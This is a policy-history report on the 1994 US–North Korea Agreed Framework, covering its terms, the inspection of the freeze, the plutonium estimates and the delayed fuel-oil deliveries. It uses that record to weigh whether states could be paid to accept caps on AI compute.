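# Paying for a capability freeze: the 1994 US–North Korea Agreed Framework and the case for paying states to limit AI compute

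## What was agreed in 1994, and why it bears on AI compute

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to freeze, and eventually dismantle, the reactors and related plants that could supply plutonium for nuclear weapons. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors of a different type, an assurance about US nuclear weapons, and steps towards normal diplomatic and trade relations. The freeze held for about eight years, during which North Korea secretly worked on a second way of making bomb material. The deal broke down in 2002–03.

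Some researchers want states to agree to limit the computing power used for advanced AI. A state that expects to lose from such a limit could ask for something in return, as North Korea did. The 1994 deal has a long enough record to show how such a bargain can turn out.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in a running reactor when some of the uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Operators then remove the spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant dissolves it and chemically separates the plutonium.

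North Korea had built graphite-moderated reactors, which run on natural uranium and whose spent fuel is well suited to weapons. In exchange, it was to get light-water reactors, which also produce some plutonium. But these need imported enriched fuel, which a supplier can cut off, and they have to shut down for refuelling, so inspectors can more easily notice missing fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* fairly called them "less useful for obtaining weapons grade material".

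The uranium route needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want around 90 per cent. Enrichment raises the share. It is now done in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each separate the isotopes only slightly, so hundreds or thousands are linked together.

Reactors are hard to hide because they are large and must discharge heat, and satellite images can often show whether one is running. Reprocessing releases gases that instruments can detect at a distance. A centrifuge hall is harder to find because it draws modest power, resembles an ordinary industrial building and fits underground. Inspectors can check that a known reactor stays idle, but they must find a centrifuge plant before they can monitor it.

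### The exchange, clause by clause

The *Agreed Framework* (1994) has four parts. Robert Gallucci signed for the United States and Kang Sok Ju, a first vice-minister of foreign affairs, for North Korea.

The first part contains the material trade. North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities within one month and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, monitor the freeze throughout. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* lists the frozen facilities: a 5-megawatt reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, a 50-megawatt reactor under construction there, and a 200-megawatt reactor under construction at Taechon. North Korea had to finish dismantling them only when the new reactors were complete. Until then, the two governments would find a safe way to store the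 spent fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor, and North Korea would not reprocess it.

The United States would "make arrangements for" light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. It undertook to organise a consortium that would finance and supply the reactors, and to use its best efforts to secure a supply contract within six months, but it did not promise to build or pay for the reactors itself. In talking points explaining the text, American officials said the money would come chiefly from South Korea, with a major contribution from Japan.

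Heavy fuel oil, a low-grade oil for power and heating plants, was to provide energy until the first new reactor ran. Deliveries would start within three months and rise to 500,000 tonnes a year. The talking points scheduled 50,000 tonnes for the first three months and 150,000 for the first year.

Part two deals with relations between the two countries. Within three months, both sides would reduce barriers to trade and investment, including restrictions on telecommunications and financial transactions. Each would open a liaison office in the other's capital, and they would exchange ambassadors as they made progress "on issues of concern to each side". The agreement did not specify those issues or set a date for exchanging ambassadors.

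Under part three, the United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of its nuclear weapons. The talking points were narrower and tied the pledge to North Korea's good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 treaty by which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. North Korea would resume dialogue with South Korea and take steps to implement the two countries' 1992 joint declaration, which bars both from having enrichment plants. The word "enrichment" does not appear in the Agreed Framework itself, so the agreement restricted the uranium route only by referring to that declaration.

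The last part concerns inspection. North Korea would stay in the NPT, and routine inspections of facilities outside the freeze would resume once the supply contract was in place. North Korea could delay full compliance with IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material, until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was finished, but it had to comply before any key nuclear components arrived. Full compliance included whatever steps the agency thought necessary to check North Korea's account of its past plutonium.

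So each side held something back. North Korea shut down its plants at once but did not have to dismantle them for years, and the United States and its partners would not deliver the nuclear parts of the new reactors until North Korea had let inspectors check its nuclear records. The deal was an executive agreement, so the Senate did not vote on it, but Congress still controlled the annual US funding for the oil.

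### Timeline, 1993–2006

Most of these dates come from the Arms Control Association. KEDO is the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, the consortium that delivered the oil and was to build the reactors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT |
| 1 April 1993 | The IAEA finds North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and refers the case to the UN Security Council |
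| June 1993 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal one day before it would take effect |
| 21 October 1994 | The two governments sign the Agreed Framework |
| 9 March 1995 | The United States and its partners establish KEDO |
| April 1996 – April 2000 | Technicians seal the spent fuel at Yongbyon in containers, with American funding |
| August 1997 | KEDO holds a ground-breaking ceremony at the reactor site, Kumho; several years of site preparation follow |
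| 1998 | North Korea test-fires a Taepo Dong-1 missile |
| June 2000 | The United States eases some sanctions |
| August 2001 | KEDO breaks ground for the reactors themselves |
| August 2002 | KEDO pours the first reactor's concrete |
| 4 October 2002 | American officials confront North Korea over uranium enrichment |
| November 2002 | KEDO decides to suspend the oil; shipments stop by December |
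| 12 December 2002 | North Korea announces that it will restart the frozen facilities |
| 31 December 2002 | IAEA inspectors leave after North Korea expels them |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day |
| 1 December 2003 | KEDO suspends reactor construction |
| 31 May 2006 | KEDO ends the reactor project |

### AI compute and the case for capping it

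AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Researchers often measure it by speed or by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Speed is often given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip.

The most detailed plan for limiting AI compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000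 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed, and about four years at half speed, so an unmonitored owner could not quickly reach the banned level. The ceiling is strict, since by the draft's own figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

Scher and colleagues argue for targeting chips because frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and very few companies can make them. Software and ideas can't be tracked in the same way. They also argue that nobody can stop alone, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the race a coordination problem, in which no one gains from a machine that escapes control but everyone sees benefits in more capable AI up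 to that point.

The case rests on a view of the danger that many governments do not share, and the draft acknowledges serious drawbacks: forgone benefits, losses to industry and financial markets, the loss of the American lead, and secrets that might leak through inspections. Technical progress would also weaken a fixed ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, after three years a ceiling of 10²⁴ would permit models that would have taken about 27 times as much computation when the treaty began, unless the parties lowered the ceiling or also restricted research, both of which the draft provides for.

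None of this is yet a compute quota in the sense that matters for a comparison with 1994, which is an agreed ceiling on the AI compute that a state may hold or use. Such ceilings could differ between states, whereas the MIRI draft applies the same training limit to everybody. Published proposals come close to such a quota but don't quite reach it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of them and found caps on chip production in two.

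### Why a state might ask for payment

If the ceilings differ, a state with a low one gives up economic growth, the chance to catch up, and perhaps military capability. It may also doubt the danger that the limit is supposed to avert. Such a state has little reason to sign unless someone threatens it or improves the offer. One way to improve the offer is a side payment, which is money, goods or another benefit given to a state so that it accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. The oil and the reactors in the 1994 agreement were side payments.

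Payment would also give the recipient a continuing reason to comply. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers an agreement among NATO members and China in which no party can switch off another's chips. It concludes that the great powers would comply mainly out of fear for their reputations. If payments stopped when the recipient violated the agreement, it would also face a material loss, provided somebody detected the violation.

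How much the payer should offer depends on the baseline, meaning the capacity the state is assumed to reach without a deal. Suppose a state owns chips equal to 100,000 H100s, says it will own 400,000 in three years, and accepts a quota of 200,000. It has given up half of what it planned to own, but it can still double its current stock. Once the deal is in force, nobody can observe whether the state would have carried out its plans, so the two sides have to negotiate over a forecast, and the state controls much of the evidence.

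The American negotiators faced the same difficulty. The *Agreed Framework* promised oil to "offset the energy foregone due to the freeze", which the talking points defined as the output of the 5-, 50- and 200-megawatt reactors. North Korea had not finished the two larger reactors, which accounted for 250 of the 255 megawatts in that baseline.

The case raises two questions about AI. The first concerns hidden compute, meaning AI compute that a state owns, rents or uses without declaring it. North Korea froze the facilities named in the agreement but pursued uranium enrichment, which was harder to detect. A state under a compute quota might likewise use undeclared data centres or rent capacity abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden capacity to fail before other parts of enforcement, because the smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. Their analysis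 covers only technical feasibility, not whether payment would make a state more or less inclined to hide compute.

The other question is about manufactured leverage, which is capacity that a state builds, or threatens to build, mainly to be paid to stop. If payments rise with the baseline, a state can get paid more by building more. Outsiders can't easily detect this motive, because a data centre built as a bargaining chip looks the same as one built for use.

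### Where proposals stand in late 2026

No international agreement limits AI compute as of early December 2026, and the United States and China have not announced talks on one. In September President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow the development of frontier models, saying that America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. Other governments have asked for milder measures. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

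The United States and China do talk about AI. At a Washington summit in September, they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there was no major breakthrough. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that they also agreed to a regular dialogue, due to meet by November. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

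Washington tries to limit Chinese compute by refusing to sell China its most advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China has not agreed to these limits and receives nothing in return for them.

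So far, the treaty drafts have come from researchers and campaigners. Miotti (2023) proposed an early one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and revised it in September 2025. In MIRI's paper, published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

No government appears to have offered to pay another state to accept a lower compute quota, and no published treaty draft is known to contain such an offer. Koopmanschap and Barten list no payments among the inspection and enforcement measures they collected from eight proposals, but they were not looking for inducements. The closest equivalents are promises of shared benefits. A draft quoted on the forum page *international treaty for global compute caps* would commit its parties to work in good faith to spread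 the benefits of safe AI around the world, but it names no sum or recipient. Scher and colleagues suggest that security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could persuade reluctant states to join, with economic sanctions if that fails. Their draft includes a budget paid by the members of its governing council, but the money is for running the coalition.

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea would freeze its reactors and receive two new ones of a kind that outsiders could more easily supervise. Offering a state access to monitored compute in return for limiting its own would follow the same pattern.

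## What the freeze covered and what it achieved

The freeze applied to five facilities, all of which North Korea had declared to the IAEA before the deal. An annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1995) lists them: the three reactors, the reprocessing plant, and a plant at Yongbyon that made fuel rods.

| Facility | Condition in 1994 | After the freeze ended |
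|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | Had run from 1986 until that spring | North Korea restarted it in early 2003 |
| Fuel fabrication plant, Yongbyon | Had made fuel for the small reactor and rods for the 50-megawatt one | Fuel made before the freeze went into the restarted reactor |
| Reprocessing plant, Yongbyon | Had separated some plutonium in a 1990 test; second processing line nearly complete | North Korea used it in 2003 to reprocess the stored spent fuel |
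| 50-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | Unfinished | Never finished; workers were tearing it down in 2010 |
| 200-megawatt reactor, Taechon | Unfinished | Abandoned |

The IAEA understood the freeze to bar North Korea from operating these plants, building anything more at them, or starting new facilities related to them. North Korean staff could do maintenance or move nuclear material and equipment only while inspectors watched, or under some other arrangement with the agency.

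### The spent fuel

The most urgent problem in 1994 was the roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods, weighing some 50 tonnes, that North Korea had unloaded from its small reactor that spring and stored in a pool beside it. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), estimated that the rods contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Squassoni, 2003) gave a range of 25 to 30 kilograms, enough for five or six weapons. It also cited an estimate that a single reprocessing line running continuously could have separated the plutonium in three and a half to five months.

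North Korea also had a technical excuse for doing so. The rods' magnesium-alloy casing corrodes in water, so they could not stay in the pool indefinitely. American technicians therefore packed them into sealed canisters. The United States had provided about $26 million for this work, known as canning, by April 1997.

Canning the rods took four years, partly because North Korea used the work as a bargaining tool. In April 1998, when the technicians had packed 97 per cent of the rods, North Korea asked them to stop and made canning the rest conditional on American progress in carrying out the deal. According to the IAEA's 1998 report to its member states, North Korea told inspectors in June that the remaining rods were corroding and that it would have to either can or reprocess them. It also announced a plan to move 8,000 fresh rods, a full load of fuel, into the reactor building, which the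 agency said would be incompatible with the freeze. At the end of April 2000, the technicians finished canning all the rods they could retrieve.

The canisters helped inspectors track the fuel, but as Squassoni pointed out, they were no technical barrier to reprocessing. The fuel also stayed in North Korea, since the deal did not require its removal until the new reactors received their key nuclear components.

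### How inspectors checked the freeze

IAEA inspectors toured the five sites between 23 and 28 November 1994 and confirmed that the plants had shut down and construction had stopped. The agency then kept inspectors in the country until the end of 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) describes how they worked. At the three plants that had been in use, they relied mainly on seals that would show if anyone had tampered with the equipment, which they checked often, and they also used video cameras. Where North Korea did not allow seals, they could inspect at 20 to 60 minutes' notice. At the two unfinished reactors, they took photographs at the start, then returned a few times a year to check the sites against them.

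The agency was confident that operations and construction had stopped at all five sites. It was less sure about several smaller matters, which GAO described in detail.

The liquid waste at North Korea's reprocessing plant held evidence of how much plutonium the country had separated, but inspectors could not fully monitor it. The waste tanks connected to pipework that inspectors could not reach, so seals and cameras could not show whether someone was removing or diluting the liquid. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to install instruments to measure the liquid's level and density, but North Korea refused and was still refusing such measures in 2000.

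The same plant contained mixer-settlers, the equipment that separates plutonium from uranium and waste. North Korea insisted on running them briefly each month, saying it wanted them to work if the deal collapsed. Inspectors watched these runs but could not be sure there were no others. North Korea eventually accepted sensors that would record when the motors ran. These were due to be installed in October 1998, almost four years into the freeze.

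North Korea also restricted access to support buildings at the frozen sites, arguing that it had agreed to freeze only buildings directly related to its nuclear programme. American officials told GAO that they had no evidence of misuse but disliked the precedent. Inspectors got into some of these buildings only around 2001, according to that year's IAEA report.

The freeze covered components for the unfinished reactors as well as the buildings, so inspectors needed to know which components North Korea had made and where they were. North Korea said that it had produced about half the graphite blocks for the 50-megawatt reactor and none for the larger one, and that it had stopped in July 1993 because it was already discussing replacement reactors with the United States. The agency could not rule out further stocks, and North Korea would not let it take samples to confirm that the blocks were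 nuclear grade.

State Department officials replied that these problems were not central, since the programme remained frozen. That was fair for plutonium production, because inspectors could hardly have missed a running reactor or a reprocessing campaign at a plant they visited constantly. But the disputes also reflected a disagreement about why the inspectors were there. The IAEA held that the safeguards agreement North Korea had signed in 1992 as a member of the NPT was still in force, but North Korea accepted monitoring of the frozen sites only as part of its bargain with the United States.

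When the bargain ended, the monitoring gave prompt warning but could not stop a breach. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korea asked the agency on 12 December 2002 to remove its seals and cameras. The agency offered talks on moving from the freeze to ordinary safeguards, and North Korea answered that the freeze was none of the agency's business. Between 21 and 24 December, North Korean staff cut the seals and disabled the cameras at the reactor, the fuel pool and the reprocessing plant. The last two inspectors left a week later.

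### The postponed account of past plutonium

The deal left open the agency's older question of how much plutonium North Korea had already produced. In 1992, North Korea reportedly declared about 90 grams and said it had reprocessed damaged fuel rods once. Inspectors concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989. Western intelligence agencies thought in 1994 that it had produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and other estimates ran to four or five.

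Many analysts believe that North Korea removed some or all of the small reactor's fuel in 1989, in which case the plutonium from those rods could have gone into weapons. The rods removed in 1994 held clues about this, because spent fuel contains radioactive by-products, some of them short-lived, that show how long it was in the reactor. North Korea had already spoiled part of the evidence by unloading the reactor without letting inspectors select and secure a sample of rods, a loss that the IAEA called irreversible. The agency hoped to measure the rods during canning, but North Korea refused, calling this premature.

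The deal gave North Korea grounds to refuse, because the full account was not yet due. A "significant portion" of the reactor project had to come first, which the later supply contract defined as the first reactor's containment structure, turbine and auxiliary buildings. American officials expected the checks to begin in about 1999. By 2000 the reactors were running late, and *Presentations by David Albright* put the date at around 2004. The IAEA said the work would take three to four years with full cooperation, so on that schedule it could not have finished before about 2007. From 1995, the agency warned that the chance of ever verifying North Korea's declaration "might be lost".

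US officials told GAO that they accepted the delay in inspections because North Korea saw it as leverage to make the Americans keep their promises and would not give it up. They also thought the risk was small. If North Korea walked away early, it would have gained some oil and technical help, and if it later refused the inspections, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. In either case, its programme would have been frozen in the meantime. Critics objected that the deal rewarded North Korea for breaking a treaty and let it withhold information that other members of the treaty had to provide.

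The officials were right about the reactors, which North Korea never got to use. Their claim that its nuclear programme would not advance was weaker. It held for the five frozen sites, but the officials had agreed to postpone the inspections that might have tested it in the rest of the country.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

The most certain gain was the plutonium that the small reactor did not produce. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) puts the reactor's output at about 6 kilograms a year under ideal conditions, or roughly one bomb's worth. Eight idle years therefore prevented at most about 48 kilograms. The true figure is probably lower, since the reactor had performed poorly in its early years. The freeze also kept the plutonium in the 8,000 rods out of weapons, but only until 2003.

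The two unfinished reactors were expected to produce far more plutonium. A November 2002 CIA paper, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that together they would produce about 275 kilograms a year. That is enough for about 34 bombs a year at 8 kilograms each, the usual international standard. Skilled designers can use less, and at 5 or 6 kilograms each it would be enough for 46 to 55. Slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2022) give a total of about 50 bombs a year, with about 10 from the 50-megawatt reactor and 40 from the 200-megawatt one.

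These figures describe reactors that never ran, so their importance depends on how close the reactors were to completion. In January 1995, the US Secretary of Defense told Congress that North Korea had been expected to finish the first in 1995 and the second in 1996. Ri Hong Sop, the director of the Yongbyon centre, told visiting Stanford researchers in 2004 that the 50-megawatt reactor had been within a year of completion when work stopped.

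The physical evidence showed less progress. Satellite images showed only part of the foundations for the 50-megawatt reactor's two cooling towers. A reactor one year from completion should have had most of its graphite, but North Korea had shown inspectors only about half. Ri later said the core had already been made but was elsewhere, contradicting what his government had told the IAEA. Either North Korea hid components from the inspectors or the reactor was further from completion than both governments said. The 200-megawatt reactor, four-fifths of the planned capacity, had been under construction for only two years and had no graphite, by North Korea's account.

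Thomas Hubbard, who was ambassador to South Korea when the deal collapsed, gave the best-known estimate of its effect. He told PBS's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* in February 2003 that without the freeze North Korea might have produced "as many as 100 nuclear warheads by now". A week later, Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, told PBS that the North would "without question" have had more than 100. Hubbard had also helped to negotiate the deal, so neither man was a neutral judge of it.

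By a rough calculation, the small reactor and the stored fuel could have supplied at most about 78 kilograms of plutonium by early 2003, enough for nine weapons at 8 kilograms each or 15 at 5 kilograms. To reach the estimated total, the unfinished reactors would have had to supply the plutonium for the other 85 or more. At full output, they could have made it in one and a half to three years. North Korea would have had twice that long if it had met the dates given to Congress.

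The reprocessing plant would have been a tighter limit than the reactors. Squassoni gave its capacity as 220 to 250 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If the new reactors' fuel had contained as much plutonium per tonne as the stored rods, the plant could have separated 110 to 150 kilograms a year, about half of what the reactors would have made. Separating enough for 100 weapons, at 8 kilograms each, would have taken five to seven years. North Korea could have shortened that by expanding the plant, leaving the fuel in the reactors for longer or using less plutonium per bomb. So it could have had 100 weapons by 2003, but only if nearly everything had gone well while its economy was shrinking by about 5 per cent a year, the rate Hubbard gave in the same interview.

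The estimate also assumes that the United States would not have intervened. Gallucci credited the deal with avoiding an almost certain military confrontation as well as stopping the plutonium programme. These two benefits cannot simply be added together, because a war or an air strike on Yongbyon might have destroyed the reactors expected to produce plutonium for the 100 weapons.

In *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), Christopher Lawrence of Georgetown University looked at what North Korea had lost by the time the deal collapsed, rather than guessing at warheads. He found that it had given up more than 98 per cent of its "emerging" plutonium complex. That figure must include capacity that did not yet exist, because the two unfinished reactors made up 98 per cent of the megawatts that North Korea had built or planned. North Korea permanently gave up none of the capacity that had produced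 plutonium before 1994.

But Lawrence's figure does reflect a real loss. North Korea maintained the small reactor throughout the freeze and surprised many analysts by restarting it within weeks of the freeze ending. It did not maintain the 50-megawatt reactor. When Braun and colleagues' Stanford delegation visited in the following years, they heard first of plans to resume construction, then of rust and trouble getting parts from other factories. By 2007 they judged that neither of the large reactors was likely to be worth saving. The agreement had left dismantling for later, but eight years of neglect had the same effect without further payment. North Korea never finished the reactors, though whether they would otherwise have produced thirty bombs a year is speculation.

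### Named sites and unknown ones

The freeze covered only sites that North Korea had declared to the IAEA, and so did the inspections outside the freeze, which resumed in March 1996. Those inspections covered a research reactor, a fuel store, two small experimental assemblies and about 30 locations with small amounts of nuclear material. North Korea let inspectors measure the material there, but it did not let them wipe surfaces to test for radioactive particles. Such tests were routine in other countries and can reveal undeclared work.

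To look for an undeclared plant, the IAEA would have needed "special inspections" of undeclared sites. Its safeguards agreement with North Korea provided for these, and North Korea's refusal of two of them had helped cause the 1993 crisis. The Agreed Framework did not require North Korea to accept any until the full account of its nuclear material was due. The ban on new related facilities therefore applied to the whole country, but inspectors could visit only known sites to monitor it.

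Hubbard conceded in his PBS interview that making sure North Korea was doing nothing elsewhere would have taken an "incredibly intricate complicated agreement", and that perhaps even that could not have done it perfectly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Part II Technical Note on Reaching a Denuclearization Agreement with North Korea* contrasts this with Iran, arguing that negotiations over Iran's programme could go ahead in 2014 only after the United States had concluded with reasonable confidence that Iran was running no secret enrichment plants. In Iran's case, intelligence agencies had to provide that assurance before a deal on known sites was worthwhile.

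The IAEA could not confirm that North Korea had no undeclared nuclear activities. Its inspectors had been at Yongbyon for eight years when American officials announced in October 2002 that North Korea had an undeclared enrichment programme, yet the agency had to write to the North Korean government to ask whether the report was true.

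## The fuel oil: funding, late deliveries and monitoring

North Korea froze its plutonium plants within weeks, but the oil it was owed in return was to be delivered over years. In June 1995, the two governments set 20 October as the deadline for each year's oil, beginning with the 150,000 tonnes due in 1995. A consultant to KEDO estimated that the 500,000 tonnes due in each later year equalled 45 per cent of the heavy fuel oil North Korea needed in 1996.

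### From tanker to boiler

The first 50,000 tonnes was due before KEDO existed. The US Defense Department bought it in January 1995 for $5.5 million, using money set aside for emergencies and extraordinary expenses. KEDO arranged every later shipment, buying the oil on the open market from companies in Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Tankers usually delivered 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes at a time. By July 1999, the port of Sonbong in the north-east had received 1.2 million tonnes, and Nampo and Songrim on the west coast had received 700,000.

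The original plan was to burn all the fuel oil at Sonbong's power station, which would have used about 500,000 tonnes a year at full capacity. But the station ran at only about 40 per cent of capacity, so the United States agreed to let six other plants use the oil. Between August 1995 and June 1999, Sonbong burned 59 per cent of it. Pukchang and Pyongyang took 15 per cent each, Chongjin 5 per cent, and East Pyongyang and Suncheon 2 per cent each. A small heating plant at Yongbyon took 1 per cent.

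In September 1999, GAO published a tally of the deliveries based on KEDO's records. The last column here shows GAO's cost figures divided by its quantities.

| Delivery year | Oil delivered between | Tonnes | Cost | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | January 1995 and October 1995 | 150,393 | $15.8 million | $105 |
| 1996 | November 1995 and October 1996 | 500,000 | $67.4 million | $135 |
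| 1997 | November 1996 and January 1998 | 500,327 | $65.0 million | $130 |
| 1998 | February 1998 and February 1999 | 499,910 | $48.7 million | $97 |
| 1999 (to July) | March 1999 and July 1999 | 246,777 | $25.5 million | $104 |
| Total | | 1,897,407 | $222.3 million | $117 |

The United States and its partners delivered the full quantity of fuel oil they had promised. North Korea was due 1,650,000 tonnes for the delivery years 1995 to 1998 and received 1,650,630.

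They did much worse on timing. Of the three full allotments in the table, only the one for 1996 arrived by the October deadline, and KEDO met that deadline by delivering 103,500 tonnes in October alone. A list of cargoes in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *KEDO and the Korean Agreed Nuclear Framework* (1998), the record of a hearing on KEDO's finances, shows that no tanker arrived between late October 1996 and 8 February 1997, or between 10 October and 27 December 1997. When the 1997 delivery year ended, KEDO had supplied about 412,000 tonnes, or 82 per cent of what was due. The last four cargoes had all arrived by 19 January 1998. The next year's oil did not start arriving until March, and KEDO finished delivering it four months late.

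According to GAO, deliveries were late mainly because KEDO often could not pay for the oil. North Korea's ports were also slow to unload tankers and had little storage. Politics may explain part of the first gap in deliveries. In September 1996, a North Korean submarine landed some of its crew in South Korea, and KEDO's dealings with the North gradually stopped and did not resume until January.

### Why KEDO ran short of money

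In January 1995, Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress he expected the United States to contribute $20 million to $30 million a year to KEDO. The oil alone cost about $65 million in each of the first two full years, so other governments would have had to pay more than half of that.

American diplomats asked 37 countries for money. Kuwait refused several times, and some countries gave very little, such as Greece ($25,000) and Hungary ($10,000). By July 1999, KEDO had received $207 million that it could spend on oil. The United States had given $133 million of this, the European Atomic Energy Community $51 million, Australia $9 million and all other donors together $14 million. Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department, wrote in *The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (1999) that other governments were reluctant to contribute because they had no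 say in KEDO's decisions, regarded it as an American creation, and did not want to finance what they saw as a South Korean commercial venture.

KEDO borrowed to cover the shortfall. GAO reported that on 1 May 1997 KEDO owed about $46 million, of which $27 million was due to oil suppliers and $19 million was borrowed against a fund that Japan had provided as collateral. By mid-May, seven months into the delivery year, it had supplied only 85,000 of the 500,000 tonnes. The American contribution for 1997 then arrived, but only $21 million of it was available for oil, less than half of the debt. KEDO kept borrowing and began 1998 owing $47 million.

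Volatile prices made budgeting harder. Including freight, a tonne cost more than $136 in October 1996, less than $86 in February 1999 and $123 in August 1999. At 500,000 tonnes a year, the gap between the highest and lowest of these prices amounts to about $25 million a year, as much as Christopher had expected the United States to pay in total. By July 1999, KEDO had also paid about $4 million in interest on borrowing and $3 million in charges for tankers that had to wait to unload.

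At first, Congress seems to have approved the president's yearly requests for oil money in full. Senator Craig Thomas, who chaired the 1998 hearing, said it had, as far as he could learn. But the requests were too small. For the following year the administration had asked for $35 million, although KEDO expected a year's oil to cost $55 million to $65 million even at the low prices of 1998.

Wit wrote that by late 1996 it was clear that KEDO's debt could grow until it consumed all available income. Officials did not act in time, partly because they expected opposition in Congress. He put much of the blame on the United States, which had overestimated what others would give, underestimated the cost of the oil and contributed too little itself. He also faulted Japan for refusing to give more than its collateral fund, which it said it would withdraw. On this account, Congress limited the payments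 even while approving them, because the administration was reluctant to request the full cost of the oil.

### North Korea's complaint and the 1998 hearing

North Korea wanted the oil in regular monthly deliveries, which would have meant about 42,000 tonnes a month. It also wanted KEDO to commit to dates and provide a schedule of all future shipments. A plant manager would want the same, since a power station can't easily use a fifth of its yearly fuel in one month and then none for the next three.

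North Korea's complaints became more threatening as the debt grew. When KEDO's executive director, Desaix Anderson, visited the country in November 1997, officials told him that some of their colleagues wanted to resume the nuclear programme because KEDO was moving too slowly. They were also unhappy about American sanctions and the pace of the reactor project. In May 1998, a month after North Korea interrupted the canning of its spent fuel, its foreign ministry warned that if the United States kept repeating "empty words", the consequences would be "unpredictably serious".

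When the Senate subcommittee met on 14 July 1998, KEDO had delivered 152,000 tonnes of that year's oil. Another 66,000 tonnes were due by the end of the month, after which KEDO would have no money left. Anderson told the senators that KEDO would have to deliver about 95,000 tonnes a month from August to meet the October deadline.

Rust Deming, a senior State Department official, called North Korea's accusations "completely ill-founded". He said that the United States had not always met the October deadline but had delivered each year's oil by the end of the calendar year. That was wrong for 1997, because the cargo list his own department supplied for the record shows two tankers arriving in January 1998. Robert Gallucci, who had left government by then, argued more narrowly that North Korea had asked for monthly deliveries but the United States was not obliged to provide them. This was a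 fair reading of the deal, which set only a yearly amount, but KEDO had also missed the yearly deadline.

Gallucci also argued that the oil was cheap. He thought the American share might come to $50 million a year. He said that even a limited reinforcement of American troops in the region would have cost far more, and officials in 1994 had expected to need one if the United Nations imposed sanctions on North Korea.

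The State Department planned to cover the shortfall by moving money from other parts of the foreign aid budget. It also wanted to use $10 million that Congress had approved on the condition that other countries match it, which they had not done. American contributions to KEDO doubled from $25 million in 1997 to $50 million in 1998 (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

That autumn, Congress threatened the payments. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan on 31 August, and American intelligence agencies suspected that it was building an underground nuclear site. *Breach of Contract in Korea* (Cirincione and Wolfsthal, 1998) described the two bills then under negotiation. The House bill contained no money for the oil. The Senate bill provided the $35 million, but only if the president certified that North Korea was not supplying missiles to states that sponsored terrorism and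 was not pursuing any nuclear capability outside the deal. Congress eventually approved the money on condition of progress towards curbing the missile programme and inspecting the suspected site, though the president could waive these conditions.

The concern about missiles was reasonable, but the Agreed Framework does not mention them. Congress was adding terms to a bargain that North Korea had been carrying out at the frozen sites for four years. Congress could do this because it had never voted on the deal, which meant the American negotiators had offered something they could not guarantee.

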